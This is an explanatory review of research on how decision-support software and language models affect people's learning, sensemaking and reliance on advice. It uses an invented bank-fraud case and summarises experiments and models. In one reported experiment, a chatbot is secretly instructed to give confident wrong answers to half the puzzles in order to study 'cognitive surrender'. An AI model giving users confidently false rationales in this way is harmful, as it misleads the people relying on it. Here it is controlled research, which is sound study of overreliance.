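# How algorithmic decision support changes the way people learn, make sense of situations and decide

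## Learning, sensemaking and deciding, and where a system enters them

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert, a recommendation or an answer and leaves the final decision to that person. A judge may see a risk score before setting bail, and a radiologist may read a mammogram that a program has already marked. Organisations buy these tools hoping to improve decisions, but the tools also change their users' work by doing part of the analysis that users once did themselves. This affects how people learn the job, how they work out what is going on in a case, and how they choose what to do.

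*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) traces the ambition to make decisions scientific to the 1960s, when enthusiasts for operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, hoped it might even replace human decision-makers. By the 1980s practitioners were losing interest in the mathematics. Optimism returned around 2010 with "big data", and again with machine learning, which derives its rules from past records, and with large language models, which produce text. For the person using the system, the change in output probably matters more than the change in method. Older models mostly produced a number, whereas a language model writes a paragraph about what the number means, and some systems now carry out the step that the paragraph recommends.

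### A case without a system

In this invented example, an investigator in a bank's fraud department gets a case from a colleague. A retired man has sent four payments in two days to someone he had never paid before. The investigator pulls six months of transactions and the login records. She first suspects account takeover, meaning that a thief has the man's password. Then she notices that all four payments came from his own phone, at his home, at the hours when he usually banks, which a thief would be unlikely to manage. She now thinks he may be sending the money himself because somebody has talked him into it. She calls him, he is evasive, and she blocks the fifth payment.

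The choice at the end was easy, but she spent most of the hour finding out what was happening. Researchers call this process sensemaking. It involves fitting observations to an explanation and revising either one. Her frame is the working explanation she uses to select and interpret what she sees, and it changed from a thief to a swindler on the telephone.

### How people make sense of things

Scholars have never agreed on whether sensemaking takes place within one person's mind or between people, or on whether it happens continuously or only when something surprises us.

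Karl Weick, an organisation theorist, treated sensemaking as something that happens between people and is closely tied to action. *Organizing and the process of sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes people turning their circumstances into a situation that they grasp in words and that serves as "a springboard into action". On this view, people want a plausible story more than an accurate one, because a plausible story is enough to act on. Weick's best-known case is the Mann Gulch wildfire of 5 August 1949, in which thirteen men died. According to Psych Safety's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, a summary of his 1993 paper of the same name, the crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. Weick attributed the disaster to a linked collapse of sensemaking and the crew's role structure. This is one case, reread decades later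 from a book, so it can't show how often such stories mislead, but it does illustrate why they matter. People who understand a situation as "account takeover" will reset the password, which does nothing for a man who is sending the money himself.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, shifted attention to how individuals think. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A person uses the frame to identify the elements of the situation, understand how they relate, and separate the messages that matter from the noise. What counts as data therefore depends on the frame. Nobody would look at the make of the customer's phone, for example, until a frame made it relevant. Sieck and colleagues also hold that the first one or two key pieces of data act as anchors that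 affect which frame a person adopts, and that the frame then guides what she looks for next.

They list six things that people do with frames. The investigator elaborates her frame when she looks for other payments by the same thief, and questions it when she sees the phone. She could then preserve the frame by supposing that the thief stole the phone too, compare it with a rival frame, or drop it and reframe. If the file had made no sense to her at all, she would have been seeking a frame.

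Sieck and colleagues studied army specialists in information operations, which aim to influence what adversaries and local people believe. They found that experts and novices reasoned in broadly the same ways, but that experts knew more patterns and local cause-and-effect links. This knowledge was mostly in fragments, which the experts assembled as the situation required.

In one of their exercises, participants read about Serb students in Kosovo whom US troops had been escorting to college by bus. As the troops reduced the escort, the number of riders fell from 60–80 a day to 10. Most participants (73%) recognised the drop as the main problem, but few asked why the students had stopped riding: 10% of laypeople, 4% of trained novices, 23% of people with field experience and half of the expert group. In the real incident, the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus. Only three participants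 guessed that the students' families were making the decision. In this small sample, more experienced participants asked better questions but did not give more correct answers. The result is still useful because finding the answer starts with asking why the students had stopped riding, which is not a technical question.

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, of the Palo Alto Research Center, approached sensemaking as tool designers. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, describes the work of intelligence analysts as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst seeks information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, she develops, over several rounds, the mental model that best fits the evidence. She can move from evidence to a theory, or from a theory back to the search for evidence.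 Pirolli finds the same pattern in everyday tasks such as understanding an illness or choosing a laptop.

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) adds that different operations in sensemaking draw on different mental and external resources, and that people change how they represent a problem to reduce the resources needed to work on it. Rojo's class slides on Pirolli and Card's work, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, describe the cycle that Russell and colleagues proposed: choose a representation, encode the data in it, collect whatever does not fit (the "residue", which in the investigator's case was the login records), and use the residue to find a better representation.

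Suppose she had drawn the payments and logins as a timeline on paper. That would have been cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People have always done this, and the timeline would have helped her see the mismatch. It would have spared her memory but left the inference to her. A machine's written conclusion offloads much more because it makes the inference too.

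### Taking advice

Psychologists study the final choice with a set-up called the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, has sole authority over the decision. An advisor, who may be a person or a program, supplies an opinion. In the usual experiment the judge makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate, and the researcher computes how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

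If the investigator's initial estimate of the chance of fraud is 30%, the model's estimate is 80%, and she settles on 45%, she has moved 15 of the 50 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she fully adopted it.

Judges in these experiments tend to stay too close to their own first opinion. Researchers have suggested that this is because people know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's, because they start from their own figure and adjust too little, or because they think they are better at the task. But people rely on advice too much when a task is hard and too little when it is easy, and they give more weight to advice that they asked or paid for.

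The set-up is clean, but it leaves out two things about real work. First, it requires an initial estimate, and an investigator who opens a file with the score already at the top never forms one. Second, it treats advice as a point on a scale, but a paragraph that describes the case as an account takeover both raises her estimate and shapes how she interprets everything else she reads. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over correct information that contradicts it, deal with part of this.

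### Performing well and having learned

Performance is how well someone does a task now, with whatever help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what that person can do, and it shows only later, on new cases or without the help. One can improve without the other. A trainee with good software may close forty files a day but none when the software is down. Another trainee, who digs through raw records, may seem slow all year but become the better investigator by the end of it.

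Measuring what people can do without a tool requires testing them. In *Human-computer sensemaking models and the challenges of incorporating artificial intelligence*, Pirolli outlines the simplest design, in which people take a test before using the tool, do the task with it, and take another test afterwards. The tests measure unaided performance, while output during the task measures assisted performance. A bank that tracks closed files has only the second measure.

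Rojo cites classic work on chess, which found that strong players had ordinary memories but an unusual ability to recognise positions. Sieck and colleagues likewise attribute experts' advantage to a repertoire that grows with experience. If they are right, every file the investigator works through is also practice. When software does some of the work, the amount of practice left should depend on which part it does.

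### What a system can take over

Meyer suggests treating decision support as a kind of automation, which a standard definition describes as a device or system that wholly or partly performs a function that a human operator did or could do. The useful question about any tool is therefore which function it performs. The next example returns to the retired man's account, this time at a bank that has bought every tool available.

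| Form of support | What reaches the investigator | Her step that it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The account appears in her queue because a model picked it out | Noticing that something is odd |
| Filtering | Twelve transactions out of four hundred, and no login records | Searching, and judging what is relevant |
| Scoring | A fraud risk of 87 out of 100 | Weighing the evidence |
| Explaining | A paragraph that describes the pattern as account takeover | Building a frame |
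| Answering | A reply when she types a question about the payee | Finding and reading the record |
| Recommending | Advice to reset the password | Comparing possible actions |
| Acting | Notice that the software has already reset it | Deciding beforehand |

The last row is a borderline case for this subject. When the software acts first, the investigator no longer makes the final decision and only reviews what the software has done.

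"Explaining" is also ambiguous. It can mean telling her which features of the account raised the score to 87, or telling her what happened to the customer. The paragraph on her screen reads as if it describes what happened to the customer, but it may be little more than those features put into prose.

Now suppose that she gets only the score and the written summary. She reads that the customer made four payments to a new payee within two days, that this is unusual for him, and that the pattern is consistent with account takeover. All of this is true, but the summary omits the phone. When she worked alone, she came across the login records because she had to collect the file herself. Now she has no prompt to check them. In Klein's terms, the summary has given her both the anchor and the frame, and framing the case as account takeover does not prompt her to call the customer and ask who has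 been ringing him.

She can still open the login records, but whether people in her position do so is a question for experiments. The summary omitted those records because somebody at the bank or its supplier decided which sources it would draw on. This illustrates Meyer's main argument, that decision support involves human choices at every stage, including the choice of data sources. A different choice could have helped her. Pirolli and Card wanted tools that would widen the range of hypotheses an analyst considers and direct more of her attention to evidence that does not fit. A summary that mentioned the phone in its first line, with two rival explanations beside it, might lead her to the swindler in five minutes. It might also teach a novice about a kind of fraud he had never seen.

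### Looking something up and delegating

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish delegation from simply seeking information. A person delegates when she adopts a system's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation of her own. Someone who asks a language model for background is therefore not necessarily delegating, but she may be if she accepts its answer as the basis for action.

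If the investigator asks the system whether the payee is new, she is looking something up. If she resets the password based on the summary alone, she has delegated. If she reads the summary, opens the login records, considers whether a scam is involved and still resets the password, she has not delegated, although the bank's records show the same outcome. This complicates research, because agreement between a person and a system is easy to count, but the checking that preceded it usually is not. The definition also sets no threshold for "limited", so researchers measuring delegation must choose one. It does not imply that delegating is a bad idea, since the system may be right and checking takes time.

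Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are mainly concerned with members of the public who ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts or money, and they acknowledge that there is limited evidence of delegation as they define it. Most of the studies they cite measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe what people relied on when they decided. In some workplaces, the more visible pattern is that people don't use the tool. Meyer cites a review of decision support in clinics by Kouri and colleagues (2022), which found that practitioners used the system in an average of 34.2% of the events in which they could have.

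## What the theories predict

Much of the theory about decision support dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when psychologists and accounting researchers predicted what would happen to people when a machine took over part of their work. Many recent arguments about language models build on these theories. Some of the theories predict that users lose skill and look at less of the evidence, while others predict that users learn from the tool or put the time it saves to better use.

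### Skills that people stop using

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, starts from the observation that designers of process plants and cockpits automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators who no longer run the process by hand get no practice. Their physical skills decay, so a former expert who takes over may send the plant into oscillation, as a beginner would. Their knowledge decays too, because people recall best what they use often and build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time. Yet operators take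 over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than average.

Watching the machine does little to keep the operator ready to take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance research to argue that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a source where almost nothing happens. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so he is badly placed to judge its decisions.

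In what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, people who move from doing a task to supervising it lose track of the situation and perform worse when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to software agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an older remedy, which is to keep the operator involved by using intermediate levels of automation, between full human and full computer control.

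Bainbridge's argument about automation applies only partly to decision support, which falls between manual work and full automation. A fraud investigator who reads a summary and then decides does more than an operator who watches dials. But Bainbridge also discusses advice, and thinks people who follow it react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent".

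Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. Its most useful point for researchers may be that the first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. If that is right, studies of experienced professionals who have just received a tool will understate its effects on people who train with it from the start.

### Cheaper ways to decide

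Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, summarise the explanation that a decision aid changes how much mental effort each way of deciding takes, and so changes how people search for and use information. This explanation came out of work such as *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (Todd and Benbasat, 1992), which pointed out that studies had not supported an assumption made by early designers of decision aids. They had assumed that people with more processing power would analyse problems in more depth and so decide better.

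Suppose the investigator has forty alerts and time for ten. She could rate every alert on five features, weight the ratings and add them up, or she could discard everything under £1,000 and work through what remains. Software that sorts alerts by amount makes the shortcut even easier, while software that does the weighting and adding makes the thorough method almost as easy as the shortcut. The effort theory therefore predicts that people will drift towards whichever method the aid makes easy, whether or not it is thorough. The designer can choose which method that is. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* examines how designers of decision support systems (DSS) could use this effect to guide users towards better strategies.

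Chu and Spires (2000) objected that saving effort is not enough to change how people decide, because the quality of the decision each strategy yields also matters. The right fix therefore depends on why the investigator skips the login records. If it is because opening them is tedious, the bank should put them one click away. If it is because she expects them to add nothing, easier access won't help, and she needs to see how often those records have changed the answer.

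### When the system leads the decision

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published their theory of technology dominance in 1998. They wanted to explain why large professional firms had almost entirely abandoned "expert systems", programs meant to spread specialists' knowledge, only a decade after promoting them. TheorizeIt's summary, *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), defines dominance as the state in which primary control of a decision has passed from the user to the decision aid.

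The theory begins with reliance, because a tool can't dominate people who ignore it. Inexperienced people rely on an aid because they have little else to go on. Experienced people rely on it when the task is hard, when they know the tool, and when it works through the problem roughly as they think an expert would. The theory predicts that an expert can question the system's answer as she would a colleague's, while a novice can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. The novice also often gathers and interprets the facts entered into the system, so she may enter a poor reading of the case and accept the answer it produces.

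Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) explain this further in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*. They propose that novices put more mental effort into the software's tasks than into the problem, and that a system that forces them through fixed steps makes this worse. They cite a 2011 experiment by Seow on internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent error and fraud. Novices who got more guidance from the system missed more of the weaknesses it had not listed than novices who had to explore on their own.

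The theory predicts that over the years individuals lose skill and the profession stops advancing, because its members no longer argue about how to do the work. Sutton and colleagues write that deskilling "invariably" follows prolonged use. This is hard to reconcile with one of their propositions, that systems designed to show novices the pattern behind a judgement will leave them with better knowledge. The weaker claim that the outcome depends on the design seems more plausible. The theory also gives a reason to distrust averages, because a tool that helps experts and harms novices could look useless or harmless in a study that pools the two groups.

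### Learning with help

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but help people retain more. Examples include spreading practice out, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall an answer before looking it up. Retrieving an answer strengthens the memory of it, and a failed attempt shows the learner what she doesn't know. A system that supplies the answer immediately makes the work go more smoothly but removes both benefits.

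But a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. A trainee who faces four hundred transactions with no idea what to look for learns very little. Scaffolding, an idea that David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross developed in the 1970s from research on tutoring, addresses this problem. The tutor takes over the parts that are still beyond the learner so that she can practise the rest, and in later versions of the idea the tutor withdraws the help as she improves. Fraud software that gives the same help on every case leaves out this withdrawal. It could instead highlight the login records on a trainee's first twenty cases, then ask her which records she wants, and eventually show her nothing until she has reached a view.

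People also learn by watching someone better. According to Albert Bandura's account of observational learning, the learner has to pay attention, remember what she saw, be able to try it, and have some reason to. A risk score of 87 gives her nothing to imitate, but a display of which records the program compared and what each one added gives her much more. If the program outperforms her colleagues, the display also lets her watch a better performer than the bank could otherwise offer her, though she may copy its mistakes too.

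The last argument on this side is the designers' old assumption that relief from routine work frees attention for harder work. This holds only if the bank doesn't fill the hour the tool saved the investigator with more files, and if the routine work is dispensable. Bainbridge objects that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. Collecting the retired man's records by hand was a chore, but the investigator discovered by doing it that the payments came from the man's own phone.

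Yan and Gašević (2026) argue in *Agentivism* that work with an AI system leads to lasting ability when the learner delegates selectively, checks what comes back, reworks it into something she could explain and use herself, and then manages with less support. These steps are sensible, but they are part of the paper's definition of learning, so no experiment could show that learning happens without them. An experiment could refute the narrower claim that, among people of equal ability, those who check and rework the system's output will later do better alone than those who accept it.

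### Six hypotheses

These theories yield six hypotheses. The right-hand column gives a result that would count against each one.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 Anchoring | Advice that people see first pulls their judgement towards it, even when it is wrong | People who see wrong advice first give the same answers as people who see none |
| H2 Narrowing | People consider fewer explanations and less evidence | On the same cases, users raise as many explanations and open as many records as non-users |
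| H3 Substitution | People fail to learn, or forget, what the system does for them | After long use, they do that step unaided as well as comparable people who kept doing it |
| H4 Scaffolding | Support raises unaided performance | Without the system, its former users do no better than people who spent the same time working without it |
| H5 Self-reinforcement | Reliance lowers skill or confidence, which raises reliance | Skill and confidence hold up under heavy use, or they fall and reliance does not rise afterwards |
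| H6 Convergence | Users of one system come to share interpretations and errors | Their mistakes on the same cases overlap no more than those of people who work without it |

Some of these are harder to identify than the table suggests. Anchoring, for example, can look like reasonable trust, because moving towards advice is often sensible when the advisor may know something. Timing helps to distinguish the two, since someone who weighs advice on its merits should reach the same conclusion whether she sees it before or after forming her own opinion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with a system's decision more often when they saw it first.

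Narrowing isn't always a fault either. An investigator who opens three records instead of twelve saves time if the other nine are irrelevant. H2 matters most when the unopened records contain a fact that would have overturned her explanation.

H3 and H4 could both be true of the same tool, although they seem to make opposite predictions about unaided performance. Well-written summaries might teach her to recognise a kind of scam she had never seen, while she gets worse at searching raw records because she no longer does it. A single score for "skill" would combine the gain and the loss.

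H5 needs evidence in both directions. If heavy users turn out to be less skilled, the tool may have weakened their skills, or less skilled people may have relied on it more from the start, as the theory of technology dominance predicts for novices. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion (2023)*, a case study from accounting, describes one way the circle can form, through inattention. Reliance makes workers and their organisation complacent. Workers become less mindful of their work, of maintaining their competence and of checking the output, and their skill erodes without them or their managers acknowledging it. By contrast, an anecdote from Bainbridge suggests that people who still have a skill may go out of their way to keep it. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with the value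 of skill to the person who has it, including the knowledge that he can take over when he must.

### A model in which skill and reliance change together

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put H5 into equations. Their model follows one person through many similar tasks. Let S be her unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and d the share of tasks that she delegates. The system has a fixed skill, A, on the same scale. With the letters changed to match the example further on, the model is:

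rate of change of S = S(1 − S) × [(1 − d)(1 − S) − ΔdS]

rate of change of d = κd(1 − d) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does herself, and learns more when she has more left to learn. She forgets in proportion to what she delegates, and Δ sets how strong forgetting is relative to learning. In the second equation, she delegates more when her shortfall from perfect performance is larger than the system's and less when it is smaller, and κ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors S(1 − S) and d(1 − d) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

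If the delegation share d never changes, skill always settles at (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + Δd), wherever it began. If d responds to performance, a person ends up either with full skill, delegating nothing, or with no skill, delegating everything. Which of these happens depends on her initial skill and delegation share, which Huang and Vishnoi call path dependence. With the default settings for their plots (A = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), the boundary between the two outcomes passes through the point where skill is 0.5 and the delegation share is one third. Of two people who both start with a skill of 0.5, one who initially delegates 30% of her tasks ends up doing them all herself, and one who initially delegates 37% ends up doing none.

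Improving the system or overestimating it moves the boundary so that more starting points lead to the low-skill end. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts below the system's level eventually performs worse than she would have without it, though she may gain from it at first. A better system can prolong the apparent gain, which would make the eventual loss harder to foresee.

The proofs concern the model's equations, and Huang and Vishnoi say they have not calibrated the model to real behaviour. The long-run result also depends heavily on the assumption that every learner eventually becomes perfect without the system, so any imperfect system must eventually do worse than the learner would have done alone. Many real people stop improving well short of perfection. For someone who would have levelled off below A, full delegation produces better work than she would have done alone,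 for as long as the system keeps running. The model gives good reason to worry about what she could do without the system, but much weaker reason to worry about her output while she has it.

### A simpler illustration

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It keeps the share delegated, d, fixed and leaves out the factors that hold the variables in range. Each month, skill changes by

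g(1 − d)(1 − S) − kdS

where g is the rate of learning and k the rate of forgetting. Skill stops changing when the two terms balance, which happens at

S = g(1 − d) ÷ [g(1 − d) + kd]

If g = 0.1 and k = 0.02, learning is five times as fast as forgetting. The skill of someone who delegates half of her cases then settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 0.83. If she delegates nine tenths, it settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.028, or 0.36. Delegating the first half of the work therefore lowers her skill by 0.17, and delegating the next two fifths lowers it by another 0.47.

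The loss of skill is also slow. Suppose the investigator's skill has settled at 0.83 and the bank then buys a better tool, so she delegates nine tenths of her cases instead of half. After three months her skill is 0.79, a drop that a small study could easily miss. It is 0.70 after a year, and after four years it is 0.48 and still falling.

Forgetting makes the loss permanent. If k is zero, anyone who keeps even a few cases for herself eventually reaches full skill, and delegation only delays her. With forgetting, the final level depends on d and on the ratio of k to g, which plays the same role as Δ in the larger model. If she delegates half of the cases, she ends up at 0.83 with the ratio of 0.2 used here, but at 0.33 with Huang and Vishnoi's default of 2. The example therefore shows the shape of the effect but does not indicate its size in any real job. It also assumes that all cases are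 equally instructive. If the tool takes only the routine ones, the remaining cases may teach her more per hour, as the argument about freed attention implies.

H4 depends most on the assumption that a delegated case teaches nothing. Adding a term hd(A − S) relaxes this assumption by pulling a person's skill towards the system's level whenever she studies its output. With h = 0.05 and A = 0.9, the person who delegates nine tenths of her cases now settles at 0.69 instead of 0.36. She would still have done better with no system, because practice alone still leads to perfect skill. Huang and Vishnoi tested a similar term in their model and found that it raised the low-skill end point above zero but did not remove it.

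For H4 to hold in the long run, practice alone must stop improving her skill at some point. Suppose her ceiling without help, M, is 0.6, so that (1 − S) in the learning term becomes (M − S). She now settles at 0.62 if she delegates half of her cases and 0.64 if she delegates nine tenths, slightly above the 0.60 she would reach alone. In general, the system raises her final skill when h(A − M) is greater than kM, meaning that what she learns from a system better than she could become alone outweighs what she forgets through disuse. Whether H3 or H4 holds therefore depends on how much people learn from the cases they delegate and how good they would have become by themselves.

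### Many users and one system

The equations describe one person, but H6 is about groups. Suppose two investigators each miss one scam in ten, and their misses are unrelated. If both check every file, one scam in a hundred gets past them. Now suppose a system cuts each investigator's misses to one in twenty but makes them miss the same scams. Five scams in a hundred now get through, even though both investigators have improved. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use Kleinberg and Raghavan's term for this kind of risk, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers may do worse collectively by relying on one algorithm that makes each of them more accurate.

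Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that delegation also creates a feedback loop. Developers train language models on what people write and do. People then make decisions with the models' help, those decisions add up to collective outcomes and habits, and records of them become training data for later models. At the bank, the investigator resets the retired man's password because the summary described an account takeover, and she closes the file as a takeover. If the supplier trains its next model on closed files, the training data will include this mislabelled case.

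This differs from "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose information. Developers can limit that loss by filtering out machine-written text or keeping older data. Filtering wouldn't remove the investigator's file, because a person wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop in software agents, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

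The strength of these effects depends on measurable factors. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list the number of providers, how similar their models' answers are, how much the systems adapt to each user, how varied the questions are, and how often people act on the advice. Convergence should be weaker where people distrust algorithms or check the advice against a rival view. The two researchers cite early experiments in which people who used generative AI produced better or more novel work individually but more similar work as a group. They know of no study that has followed the full loop from a model's advice to people's decisions and into the next model.

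## Experiments on single decisions made with advice

Much of the evidence on H1, the prediction that people's judgement moves towards advice even when the advice is wrong, comes from short experiments. Researchers give people questions with known answers and control the advice they see, so they can measure how far the advice moved each person and whether it helped. But the setting is often unrealistic, because many participants are online volunteers who have never used the tool before and lose nothing by being wrong.

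To study numerical estimates, researchers mostly use the judge-advisor set-up and compute the weight of advice, which runs from 0 for people who ignore the advice to 1 for people who adopt it fully. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier studies in which people moved 30–35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would generally have made their answers more accurate.

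Halfway is the right distance only if the advisor is about as good as the judge. If their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weight is

(own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (advisor's error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of each one's mistakes. If the judge is typically off by 20 pounds and the advisor by 10, the best weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. A high weight is therefore no proof of bias. To call it one, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and how well the person would have done alone.

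When the task is a choice between options, researchers count how often people switch to the system's answer. Many also deliberately insert wrong advice, called seeded errors, because a good system makes too few mistakes to study in a short experiment. It also makes them mostly on hard cases, where people would struggle anyway. Researchers choose at random which cases get wrong advice so that they can compare how people respond to good and bad advice on equally difficult questions.

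### One hundred cases

Suppose an investigator classifies a hundred payments as fraudulent or legitimate, first alone and then after seeing a system's answer. When the system's answer matches hers, she keeps it.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the system | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
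| Only the investigator | 10 | Switches in 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

She would have got 70 cases right alone, and the system gets 80 right. With its help she gets 79, so the bank could correctly say either that the tool improved her result by nine cases or that she made the tool's result worse by one.

Her overreliance is 6 out of 10, the share of cases in which she gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Her underreliance is 5 out of 20, the share in which she rejected a correction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. She does badly by that standard, because she switches 75% of the time when the system is right and 60% when it is wrong. If she had switched in 70% of the disagreements, chosen at random, she could have expected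 to finish with 77 correct answers, so her judgement about when to trust the system gained her two cases. With perfect judgement she would have reached 90.

How often she agrees with the system shows almost nothing about this. Her final answer matches the system's in 91 cases. A colleague who switched to the system's answer in all 20 cases where only the system was right, and in just 1 of the 10 where only he was right, would also match it in 91 cases, but he would get 89 right.

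### Aversion and appreciation

For a long time, researchers worried mainly that people would ignore good algorithms. Logg and colleagues trace this worry to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1954 that statistical prediction was superior to expert judgement and described the experts' scepticism. Researchers did not test this mistrust experimentally until decades later.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Other writers have cited the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that its finding is narrower, and that people in the control conditions of the same experiments chose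 the algorithm more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues ran experiments that kept the advice identical and changed only its label. In one, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, were given 163 pounds as advice, and could then revise their estimate. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the "algorithm" was an average. The mean weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice as a fraction of the gap, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. When Logg and colleagues asked active researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

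Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. Even the group that showed it moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's advice, which was more than the others did but still too little. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect, and an average of several hundred guesses usually deserves far more weight than one person's guess. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

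Appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. This explains part of the apparent conflict between the two papers, because people may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overrate their own competence rely on AI systems less appropriately. The kind of task matters too. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analytic review, organises the results by whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the decision calls for personal treatment.

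So the long-disputed question of whether people like or dislike algorithms has no general answer, and it matters less than it once seemed to. In the hundred cases, a bank that made the investigator more trusting would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, and it would need to know which kind does more harm.

### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Experiments with language models differ from earlier ones because the models supply reasons as well as an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it.

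Participants answered seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The best-known puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared beside the question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the questions and the obvious wrong one to the rest, each time with a short, confident rationale.

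In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot available. Those with the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. In the third experiment, held online with 450 people, half could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table gives the share of questions people answered correctly.

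| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was one that also tempts people without a chatbot, so some who "followed" it may already have believed it. The comparison with the group working alone is more reliable because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. By that comparison, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. But people opened the chat on only 53% of those questions. If those who didn't open it did about as well as people with no chatbot, the fall among those who saw the wrong advice was probably nearer 27 points.

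But the people with the chatbot did better overall. If correct and wrong advice are given equal weight, so that the chatbot is right only half the time, they averaged about 51% in the first experiment, against 46% for people working alone. This is probably because people rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than correct advice, and because wrong advice does no harm to someone who was about to make the same mistake. If the chatbot's errors had been less like human ones, they might have done more harm, or people might have spotted them more easily.

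Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender without eliminating it. But the harm did not shrink when measured against people's unaided performance. Wrong advice lowered performance by about 19 points among people with pay and feedback and by about 12 among the others. The unaided figures rest on a single question per person, so this difference could be chance, but it suggests that bad advice harmed motivated people more because they would have done much better alone.

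In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. This time limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Participants who had the time limit and correct advice were therefore more accurate than those who had neither a time limit nor advice.

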